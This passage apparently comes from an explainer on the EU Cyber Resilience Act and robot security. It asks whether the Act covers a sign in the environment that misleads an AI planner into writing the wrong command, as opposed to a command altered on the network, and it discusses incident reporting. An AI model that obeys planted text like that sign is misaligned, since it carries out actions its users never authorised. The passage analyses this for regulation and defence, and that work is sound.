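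The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network, though cars and medical devices have their own rules. Its main requirements, which apply from 11 December 2027, include protecting data and commands from changes the user did not authorise. This rule clearly covers an attack that changes "blue mug" to "red mug" on the network. A sign that leads the planner to write "red mug" is harder to classify, because nobody altered the command after the planner wrote it.

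The Act's reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. These reports could provide the first systematic count of attacks on robots in use, if manufacturers can tell an attack from a planner's ordinary mistake.
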